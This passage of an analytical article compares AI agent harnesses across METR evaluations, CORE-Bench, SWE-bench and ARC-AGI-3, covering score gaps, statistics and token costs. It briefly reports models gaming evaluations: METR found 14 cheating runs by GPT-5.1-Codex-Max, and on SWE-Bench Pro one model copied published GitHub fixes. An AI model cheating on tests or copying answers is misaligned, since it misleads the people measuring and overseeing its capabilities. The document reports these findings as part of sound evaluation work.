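METR then looked for tasks on which a product had done much worse than METR's own harness, and read the transcripts for signs of technical faults. It found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. Since METR looked for faults where the products had done badly, this check was more likely to raise their scores than to lower them. This makes technical faults a less likely explanation for the products' failure to beat METR's harnesses.

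METR also had a language model scan every run for cheating, and reviewed the flagged runs by hand. In its November 2025 evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found 14 cases of cheating in 385 runs. Counting those as failures cut the model's estimated horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. A harness that led to slightly more undetected cheating could therefore look much better than it was.

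### What the bootstrap percentages mean

Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks and runs used. For its time horizons, METR randomly samples task families, tasks and runs from its data with replacement, so a resampled data set may include some tasks twice and omit others. To compare two harnesses, METR calculates both time horizons on each resampled data set and counts how often each harness has the longer one. Claude Code had the longer horizon in 50.7% of the samples, which is close to half. This percentage is not the share of tasks Claude Code solved, and it doesn't measure how far ahead either harness typically was.

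Codex lost to Triframe in 85.5% of samples, which suggests that Triframe is better. The difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard, which would require one harness to win in about 97.5% of samples.

How large a difference could the test have missed? METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 in January ran from 170 to 729 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, that corresponds to a standard error of

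ln(729/170) / 3.92 ≈ 0.37

If the measurement for Claude Code is equally uncertain and the two errors have correlation *ρ*, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is 0.37 × √(2(1 − *ρ*)). The correlation is probably high, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both horizons, but its value is a guess. With *ρ* = 0.8, two equal estimates would be compatible with a true ratio from about 0.63 to 1.6. With no correlation, the range would be roughly 0.36 to 2.8. So Claude Code could plausibly give Opus 4.5 a horizon 50% longer than ReAct does, or a third shorter.

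Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the harnesses are equal. To show that they are nearly equal, METR would have to choose a margin in advance, such as 20%, and collect enough data for the whole confidence interval to fall inside it. METR concludes only that the choice of harness "doesn't make a huge difference" for these two models.

A bootstrap also can't correct a bias that affects every run. If METR's version of Codex had a fault that affected every task, each resampled data set would reflect the same fault. The bootstrap can't show how the harnesses would compare on a different kind of work either.

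METR had a more sensitive method available, which was to compare scores task by task. It did this for five models when it moved its testing to a new software platform. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old platform, which METR took as reasonable evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts. For o3, the horizon was 94 minutes on the old platform and 78 on the new one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon differed by more, 122 against 164 minutes, yet its task scores showed no significant difference. On a larger set of tasks, o3's two horizons were almost identical. A task-by-task comparison of Claude Code and ReAct might detect a difference that the horizons are too noisy to show, but a single significant result would need repeating.

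### A larger budget and some odd failures

To check whether the equal token budgets had lowered the products' scores, METR plotted each agent's score against the tokens it had used, counting unfinished runs as failures. The score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so METR reran that agent with 32 million. Its preliminary time horizon barely changed, so a token shortage probably doesn't explain Claude Code's result. METR didn't report a similar rerun for Codex.

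The transcripts suggest other explanations. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a short report addressed to a user, including offers such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." In ordinary use, somebody could reply and the work would continue, but these runs had no user. METR suspects that the lack of dialogue put the model in an unfamiliar situation.

In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised only at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model may be reluctant to uncheck items on its to-do list. In another task, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs it used most of its queries on an automated script that didn't print the results, so it learned nothing from them. In real research, the same mistake could waste a week's allocation of GPUs. METR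 doesn't report how often these failures occurred in ReAct, so they are only clues to what the product's extra instructions might do.

### Converting a harness gain into months

Horizons have grown so quickly that it helps to express a harness gain as the time models would take to achieve the same improvement. If horizons double every *D* months, a harness that multiplies the horizon by *r* is worth

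*D* × log₂ *r*

months of model progress. With a doubling time of four months, a harness that multiplies the horizon by 1.5 is worth 4 × 0.585, or about 2.3 months. One that doubles it is worth four months.

The 1.5-fold gain equals fewer days of model progress when models improve faster, so the answer depends on which trend one uses. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, which is close to four months, but only 89 days for models since 2024. The gain equals about 52 days of progress with the 89-day doubling time, and about 115 days with the 196-day doubling time for the whole period since 2019.

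The same formula can be used to roughly compare the effect of an internal harness with that of early access to models. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assumed that a developer might be using similarly capable models internally 60 days before release. With a four-month doubling time, a 60-day lead lengthens the horizon by about 40%, so an internal harness would have to produce the same gain to matter as much as getting each model two months early. METR's test isn't precise enough to rule out a gain of that size.

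However, equal multipliers don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to METR's assumption, so the conversion is more reasonable for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, whose horizons are several hours. The doubling time seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A 10% error would change the 2.3 months by about a week.

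### How far the result applies

METR says it isn't surprising that Claude Code and Codex failed to win easily, because people mostly use them interactively and the test had no user. The result is therefore less relevant to researchers who steer the agent as it works, as OpenAI's often do. But the test is reasonable for an agent left to work overnight, and for fully automated research, which would have no user either.

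METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared two models by how much they helped people. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took roughly 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The same design would work for comparing harnesses.

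METR also concedes that its wrappers, the code that connected the products to its testing platform, were "rough around the edges". It thinks small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could moderately improve them. Using GPT-5 may also have held Codex back, since OpenAI had a GPT-5-Codex model. METR doubts that this model would more than double the time horizon, but a doubling would still equal four months of progress on the time-horizon trend.

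METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lends some support to those doubts. The model had an estimated time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's main harness and less than an hour in Codex. The two sets of tasks weren't identical, so the size of the gap is unreliable. Still, METR also tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 in 2025 and saw no major improvement over its own harnesses.

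All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may make better use of subagents and long instructions. Starace tested 2026 models and found that, on the harder questions, a multi-agent design loosely based on Triframe beat ReAct for Anthropic's models but not for the others. METR's preliminary results for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 suggest the opposite pattern. The tasks and tools differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a poor basis for predicting which harness will suit the next model.

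The choice of tasks may matter more than the age of the models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and all of them are self-contained. Claude Code's ability to send subagents through a large codebase helps little on a task without one, and context management matters most on long tasks. The test also measures success within a generous budget, not the number of tokens used per success, which can vary far more. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) found up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task between open harnesses with similar success rates.

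METR didn't test an internal harness. The closest it has come is OpenAI's assurance, during the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, that the company had shared any internal tools or elicitation techniques "known to drastically improve performance". METR didn't verify this. If it was true, OpenAI probably had no secret harness in late 2025 that would have drastically improved the model's results on METR's tasks. But a tool that lengthened the model's time horizon by 50% might not count as a drastic improvement, and a tool that helps mainly by connecting agents to OpenAI's own systems might not help on these tasks at all.

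METR doesn't appear to have published another head-to-head test of harnesses since February, although it expected to keep measuring the differences. It now chooses a harness for each model, considering options such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex on a small set of development tasks before the main evaluation. Repeating the February test with a stronger model on the same suite would probably reveal less, because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Those tasks would give Claude Code's subagents and context management more opportunity to affect the results.

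## Coding and reproduction benchmarks with the model held fixed

METR found no clear difference between Claude Code and a simple loop when both ran Claude Opus 4.5. On CORE-Bench, the same model scored almost twice as high in Claude Code as in the benchmark team's own harness. Most large gaps in such comparisons appear where one harness suited the task badly, had a fault or ran into a limit. Public harnesses that work properly usually score within a few points of one another, at least at fixing bugs, but their costs can differ much more.

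### CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench measures how well agents reproduce published research. An agent receives the code and data behind a paper in computer science, medicine or the social sciences. It has to install the code's dependencies, run the code and answer questions about the results. In the hardest version, the only instructions are in the README file. This resembles a researcher's ordinary work more than most coding benchmarks do, although CORE-Bench includes only code that runs in under 45 minutes and covers only some of each paper's results.

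CORE-Bench is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project based at Princeton University that compares models by running them in standard harnesses. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's first 21,730 runs, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks. HAL's usual harness for CORE-Bench, CORE-Agent, accepts any model and has prompts written for reproduction tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 42% in it. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code. The team checked this over three days and published the result as *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Opus 4.5 scored 78% in Claude Code with the same automatic grading.

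When the team read Opus 4.5's answers by hand, it found that the grader had rejected correct answers on eight tasks. Some differed from the expected number by a tiny rounding error, and others relied on a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question. The team also dropped one task because its data had disappeared from the web. These corrections raised the score from 78% to 95%, which accounts for 17 points of the total 53-point rise. The other 36 points came with the change of harness. The grading errors mattered less when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored about 20%, because those agents rarely got far enough to trigger them.

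The team gives no regraded score for CORE-Agent, so comparing its 42% with the regraded 95% isn't fair. If the grader had wrongly failed CORE-Agent on the same eight tasks, its score would also rise by about 17 points and the gap would stay at about 36 points. If CORE-Agent really failed all eight, the gap would be 53 points.

Other Claude models gained less from the switch, and one did worse:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
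|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | Almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 scored below the older Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, which suggests that the harness was holding it back. The team proposes that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Tuning of the 4.5 models can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 4 also gained 14 points. The reversal for Opus 4.1 amounts to about four of the benchmark's 45 tasks and could be chance, but the gap for Opus 4.5 is about 16 tasks, which chance is much less likely to explain.

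Outsiders can use both harnesses and could get the whole 36-point gain by switching, so the gain is not evidence that Anthropic's staff have something others lack. It does show that a score from one harness can be misleading, since anyone who relied on HAL's first figure would have thought that Opus 4.5 failed at more than half of these tasks. The HAL team expects developers to build better harnesses than outsiders, because developers can train their models to suit their own harnesses. When a developer sells its harness, customers get that benefit too.

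HAL has since switched to harder tests. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a corrected version of the benchmark and 19 more tasks that extend it to physics, engineering and economics.

### Large gaps on SWE-bench

HAL also runs SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software bugs, in two harnesses. Zhang and colleagues point out that the results differ widely between the two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in one harness and 34% in the other, GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, and the gap for o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, was nearly 48 points.

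SWE-agent, which has an interface designed for editing code, beat HAL's "generalist" harness in 11 of 12 comparisons. The generalist uses the same general-purpose prompts and tools on several unrelated benchmarks. CORE-Agent beat it in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench. Kapoor and colleagues built the generalist partly to measure the effect of not specialising, so these gaps show the performance lost by using a general tool for repository work. Few research groups would use a general tool for this work when they could download SWE-agent.

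Faults can produce gaps of the same size. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a harness can fail silently and make a model look weaker than it is. Several harnesses stopped working when OpenAI removed a setting from the interface to o3 and o4-mini, and the team had to repair them. On three benchmarks, including CORE-Bench, agents ran into a problem such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. There is no evidence that a fault caused the 48-point gap for o4-mini, but a gap that large is reason to check for one.

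Changing the adapter that connects a harness to a benchmark had an even larger effect. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which the same model and harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one.

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the standard harness of Scale AI, which maintains the benchmark, and 55.4% in Claude Code. This 9.5-point difference between harnesses is about twice the 4.9-point range among the six leading models in the standard harness. Zhang and colleagues take these figures from a leaderboard kept by Morph, a vendor of tools for coding agents, and don't establish that the two runs had equal budgets or internet access.

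Internet access matters because the bugs in SWE-bench Pro come from public projects, whose fixes are on GitHub. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that one leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of them. The 114 lost tasks are almost 16% of the benchmark, more than the gap between the two Opus 4.5 scores. A harness with a web tool could therefore gain many points by giving the model access to the answers.

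Zhang and colleagues' own experiment is better controlled. They ran three models of similar strength in three harnesses of increasing complexity on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each combination. The minimal harness never shortened the conversation and didn't retry failed commands. The improved one did both, and the full one added checks of the agent's work and a way to return to an earlier state. The average scores, in percent, were:

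| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Switching from the minimal to the full harness raised the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by at most 5 points. This is decent evidence that retries and checks help, but every agent was limited to 50 steps, and the minimal harness lacked features that popular products include.

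### Small gaps between working harnesses

An agent can get different results on the same task from one run to the next, so a score gap between harnesses is hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary between identical runs. Liu and Han measured both by running seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and repeating runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching harness also changed 13%, while switching model changed 26%.

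On a larger set of 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.2. The intervals for single models were wider, but in eight of the twelve comparisons they excluded a gap of more than 5 points.

Their results for Claude Opus 5.5 come closest to testing a developer's current model in its own product. Claude Code solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hardest tasks in three runs. Mini-SWE-agent, despite its minimal design, solved 37, and OpenCode solved 38. On 391 of the easier tasks, Claude Code led both by about 2 points, but the difference isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek's own command-line harness did no better than the other three.

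Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5 in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier, and it scored within one task of its result in the current version. If that holds generally, staff who get each new version a few weeks early gain almost nothing from the early access on tasks of this kind.

There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. This is probably because OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when its reply reaches the length limit, as Claude Code does. OpenCode lost 33 attempts this way. Raising the limit increased its successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, but the improvement was not statistically significant. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks but by less than 2 on the larger set.

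*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, published in October 2026, compares harnesses on three other models whose weights anyone can download. Dan and colleagues first repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and blocked internet access. They then ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling on the remaining 642 tasks in three open harnesses, mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6%, and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%. Inkling's score varied more, from 84.1% in Pi to 89.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 91.6% in OpenCode.

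For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the only statistically significant difference between harnesses was an 11-task lead for OpenCode over Pi with Kimi K3. Part of that lead may be due to grader crashes. Both harnesses put a different version of Node in the agent's path than the grader uses, which made the grader crash on some solutions. Kimi K3 lost five attempts to these crashes in Pi and two in OpenCode, so they could account for up to three of the 11 tasks.

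Smaller studies also find small gaps between harnesses, but they use too few tasks to measure them precisely. Vats and Golev tested two models in three open harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and found gaps of 0 to 8 points, with an interval from 0 to 18 for the largest. *Harness or Model?* (2026) used 80 private tasks, which a model can't have seen in training, and found no clear winner in two comparisons. Its intervals were roughly 11 and 17 points wide, so a moderate advantage could have gone unnoticed. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a 13-point gap only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a 5-point gap about 80% of the time.

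### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

If stronger models need less help from their harnesses, a developer's advantage from having a better harness should shrink as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that stronger models do gain less from a more complex harness in bug fixing. On the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the more complex OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 percentage points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet.

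Part of that decline is inevitable, because a stronger model leaves fewer failures to fix. Mini-SWE-agent failed 47.2% of tasks with the older model and 35.1% with the newer one. OpenHands made up for about 29% of those failures with the older model and 16% with the newer one, so its contribution fell even as a share of the failures left to fix. For another leaderboard entry, listed as "Tools", that share barely changed, from 22% to 21%.

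Hu and colleagues then ran their own test on 300 tasks from the original SWE-bench Pro. For five Qwen models, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent narrowed from about 6 points with the weakest to 2.7 points with the strongest. Among five DeepSeek models, OpenCode did little for the weakest, helped those in the middle, and scored almost the same as mini-SWE-agent with the strongest, at 34.3% against 33.7%. A model may need some ability before it can use extra tools well, and a stronger one may no longer need them.

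The hardest tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* show the same pattern. Of 51 such tasks, Inkling solved 32 in OpenCode but only 21 in Pi, while the stronger GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in all three harnesses. GLM-5.3 still had seven or eight tasks left to solve, so a ceiling on the score doesn't explain why the harness made so little difference to it.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite on larger and more open-ended work. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a finished program and has to write source code, often tens of thousands of lines, that behaves the same way. Only the latest models consistently did better in the complex harness than in the simple one. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 in OpenCode and 52.3 in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1, 52.5 and 52.8 in the same three harnesses. Results were similar on GitTaskBench, where agents use existing repositories to carry out varied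 tasks.

The team added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to find the source of these gains. Dedicated tools for reading and editing files raised the ProgramBench score by 3.5 to 4.6 points. Subagents designed for work the benchmark requires, such as comparing the new program with the original, added 4.5 to 5.9 points. Subagents with generic roles such as "architecture design" lowered the score.

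Working on jq, a program for processing data files, the agent in mini-SWE-agent ran 133 experiments on the original program, and its finished code passed only 25% of the tests. With all the components added, it ran 43 experiments and passed 68%. On a calendar program, the agent in mini-SWE-agent experimented too little rather than too much. It tried the original only 3 times before it started writing code, and passed 62% of the tests. With the components added, it tried the original 45 times and passed 75%.

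Research is probably more like ProgramBench than like fixing a bug, since the agent has to decide what to test and when it has tested enough. The gap of 7 to 9 points on ProgramBench is therefore a better guide than the near-zero gaps on SWE-bench. It still gives little support for a large advantage from private harnesses, because OpenCode, which is free, came within a point of Claude Code, and the team's own modified harness recovered about four-fifths of Claude Code's gain.

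The gap may also be smaller in ordinary use, because Hu and colleagues turned off the models' "thinking", the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When Liu and Han turned off thinking in a small Qwen model, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose slightly in the other two harnesses. Their test had only 45 tasks, but it suggests that turning off thinking lowers scores most in simple harnesses.

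### How the large and small gaps fit together

A harness can make a big difference when the agent is about to run out of a resource such as context. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested two versions of one harness with a context window of only 20,480 tokens. One kept the full conversation, and the other shortened old tool results as the window filled and stepped in when the agent got stuck. The first version solved 43 of 169 tasks, and the second solved 72. *Harness or Model?* notes that the effect almost disappears when the window is wide. On ProgramBench, where the models had plenty of context left, Hu and colleagues found that compressing the conversation lowered scores by 4 to 5 points, probably because the agent lost details it still needed.

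The 50-step limit in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may have had a similar effect. In Liu and Han's runs on the hardest tasks, one DeepSeek model typically took 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. Under a limit of 50, a harness that avoids wasted steps gains an advantage it might not have if the agent could continue.

The main studies differ in all of these respects:

| Study | Models | Harnesses | Main limits | Largest gap |
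|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | One in the main test | Two versions of one harness | 20,480-token window, 8 minutes | 17 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three of similar strength | Three versions of rising complexity | 50 steps | 13 points |
| Hu and colleagues, on ProgramBench | Two strong open models | Mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode, Claude Code | 300 steps, 6 hours | 9 points |
| Liu and Han, on 445 tasks | Four, from small to leading | Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode | Time limits that varied by model | 9 points |
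| Vats and Golev | Two open models | Goose, OpenCode, OpenHands | 15 minutes | 8 points |
| Dan and colleagues | Three open models | Mini-SWE-agent, Pi, OpenCode | 50 minutes | 7.5 points |

The statistics used to summarise these results exaggerate the disagreement. Dan and colleagues report that the task explains 32% of the variance in their outcomes, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. These are shares of the variance in single attempts, which either succeed or fail, and much of that variance is luck. Suppose one harness solves 60% of tasks and another solves 40%. A single outcome, scored as 1 or 0, has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each harness's average lies 0.1 from the overall mean, so the harness contributes 0.1² = 0.01, or 4% of the total. That share looks negligible, even though a 20-point gap would matter a great deal to a user.

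The gaps between harnesses in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* are small. Averaged over the three models, OpenCode scored 95.2%, mini-SWE-agent 94.3% and Pi 92.2%. The 0.3% figure alone doesn't show that the gaps are small.

Zhang and colleagues use a different statistic, which divides how much average scores vary between harnesses by how much they vary between models. A high ratio suggests that the harness matters more than the model. Theirs is 7.8, but they chose three models of nearly equal strength, so the denominator was bound to be small. If GPT-5.4 in their table were replaced with an imaginary model that scored 30 points lower in every harness, the ratio would fall to 0.1, even though the effect of each harness would be the same.

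The same thing happens in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. With all three models included, the ratio is about 0.2. Without Inkling, it rises to about 0.8, even though the harness moves the two remaining models by less than 2 points. The ratio may help someone choosing between a new model and a new harness, if they are choosing from the same models. The gap in points is more useful for comparing insiders with outsiders, because both groups use the same model.

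A weak baseline can also make any harness look good. If a developer reported that its internal harness beat a minimal one by 13 points, a public harness such as Claude Code or OpenCode might already provide most of that gain. To check, an outsider would need the public harness's score on the same tasks, with the same limits and a working connection to the benchmark.

### Token costs and a fixed research budget

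In Vats and Golev's study, OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task with one model, while Goose, another open-source agent, used about 28,000. Most of this 40-fold difference is probably due to how tokens were counted. Goose solved about half of its tasks and took about 18 turns on each, so 28,000 tokens per solved task is roughly 750 per turn. Even mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, so Goose's total seems to leave out most of the repeated input.

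Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as one likely cause, although they consider the ratio robust. They counted the same kinds of tokens for OpenCode and OpenHands, which differed by a factor of 1.4 with one model and 1.8 with the other.

Liu and Han converted tokens into money at the developers' list prices, which is safer than comparing token counts because repeated input is much cheaper than new input. The most expensive harness cost 14% more per solved task than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, and about three times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, about twenty times as many as mini-SWE-agent. But a light harness isn't always cheaper. Mini-SWE-agent, the lightest of the three, used the most tokens with the DeepSeek model that took 141 steps in it.

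A twofold difference is a realistic example. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. If an attempt costs *t* in tokens and *c* in everything else, and succeeds with probability *p*, a budget *B* pays for about

*B* × *p* / (*t* + *c*)

successful results. Suppose a group has $30,000, each attempt uses $50 of tokens in one harness and $100 in another, and both succeed 40% of the time. If tokens are the only expense, the cheaper harness produces 240 results and the dearer one 120. To keep up, the dearer harness would need a success rate of 80%, and none of the gaps between working harnesses comes anywhere near that.

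The loss is smaller for a single hard problem. With $200, the group could make four attempts in the cheaper harness or two in the more expensive one. If the attempts are independent and a reliable test can identify a successful one, the chance of solving the problem is 87% with four attempts and 64% with two.

Many AI experiments also need GPUs. If each attempt uses $500 of computing time, the cheaper harness produces about 21.8 results and the more expensive one produces 20, which is 8% fewer instead of half as many. If the more expensive harness succeeded 45% of the time, it would produce 22.5, slightly more than the cheaper one. A group that mostly writes and analyses code should therefore track tokens per solved task closely, while a group that trains models can usually afford the harness with the higher success rate.

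## ARC-AGI-3 and the developer's own context management

Scores on bug-fixing tasks rarely differ by more than a few points between working harnesses, but on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, reports both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They date from 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing the model.

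The higher score came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. Those features are available to anyone who pays for OpenAI's API, the interface through which outside software calls its models, so they are not an internal advantage.

### Why the games reward memory

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games that each show the agent a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. On each turn the agent presses one of up to five keys, undoes its last move or clicks on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win, so it has to try things and watch how the grid changes.

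The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules the player has learned. For example, an agent might discover on level 1 that a key rotates a block and on level 2 that touching a wall ends the game, then need both facts on level 4. If it has lost them, it has to use moves to rediscover them.

Extra moves are expensive. If a typical successful human needs *h* actions to finish a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for that level is

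(*h*/*a*)²

up to a cap slightly above 100%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves in the game count. Later levels also carry more weight, so in a five-level game the last level is worth a third of the total.

Research has a similar structure. An agent that forgets why an experiment failed may run it again, and each run may take hours on a GPU.

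### The two harnesses

The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and provides no tools. At the benchmark's launch, the harness's prompt told the model that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn, so the model could keep notes there. But current models do much of their thinking in private text before they reply, and the harness didn't keep that text.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how this affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After each move, the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 grids. Some moves produce several grids because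 the game shows an animation.

The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations instead of cutting off the start. With these two settings, OpenAI raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The result combines both settings, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

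OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize found an even larger effect when it tested Astra itself on its 55 semi-private games, which it shows only to the developers whose models it tests:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
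| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores come from different rows. When both harnesses use the same reasoning effort, the gap between them ranges from 36 points at the maximum setting to more than 80 at the low setting. The differences among the Provider Adapter scores mean little, since ARC Prize runs each test only once.

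In the bottom two rows, Astra unexpectedly did twice as well in the Standard harness with no private reasoning as with a little. A plausible explanation is that without private reasoning, the model thinks in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking would move into the private text and be lost after each turn. ARC Prize doesn't explain the reversal, and a single run could be misleading, but the result is what we would expect if lost reasoning were the main problem.

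The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, compared with about $475 for the 62.7% run. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter. At maximum effort in that harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels and averaged about 52% fewer per level. ARC Prize gives no matching action count for the Standard harness.

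### What outsiders can use, and on what terms

Both settings are part of OpenAI's Responses API. A programmer keeps the model's reasoning by passing the identifier of its previous response, and can also turn on compaction. OpenAI recommends that customers do both. At launch, OpenAI said Astra would reach the API, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock within days. According to Willison, the price is $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. ARC Prize calculates its costs from public prices, so an outsider with the same access would pay about what the table shows.

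The test code is open source too, and ARC Prize lets anyone run it on the public games with their own keys. The approach is not limited to Astra. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists Provider Adapter runs with GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, both through commercial APIs.

The 62.7% and 99.9% results therefore both come from public harnesses, one generic and one that uses features supplied by the developer. The gap between them is not evidence that OpenAI's staff have a better harness than its customers. The staff did have Astra earlier, but so did ARC Prize, which published its results on launch day.

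Users can't read the reasoning that the API retains. If an agent abandons a promising idea, a researcher may not be able to find out why, and a group that switches developers halfway through a project probably can't take that reasoning along. Keeping notes in a plain file avoids both problems.

A gap of this size is also less likely in everyday research, because an ordinary coding agent can save its results to files and read them later. The Standard harness has no file system, so a model that loses its reasoning has only its replies to work from. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code, and Astra wrote programs and kept persistent notes for each game.

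An outside harness may do equally well without OpenAI's features. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports 99.95% with Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the model's verified score as 30.16%. However, the 99.95% is self-reported and presumably comes from the public games, since ARC Prize keeps the others private. Scores on the public games are weak evidence because anyone can tune a harness to those games. To make this point, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

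### Which score to use

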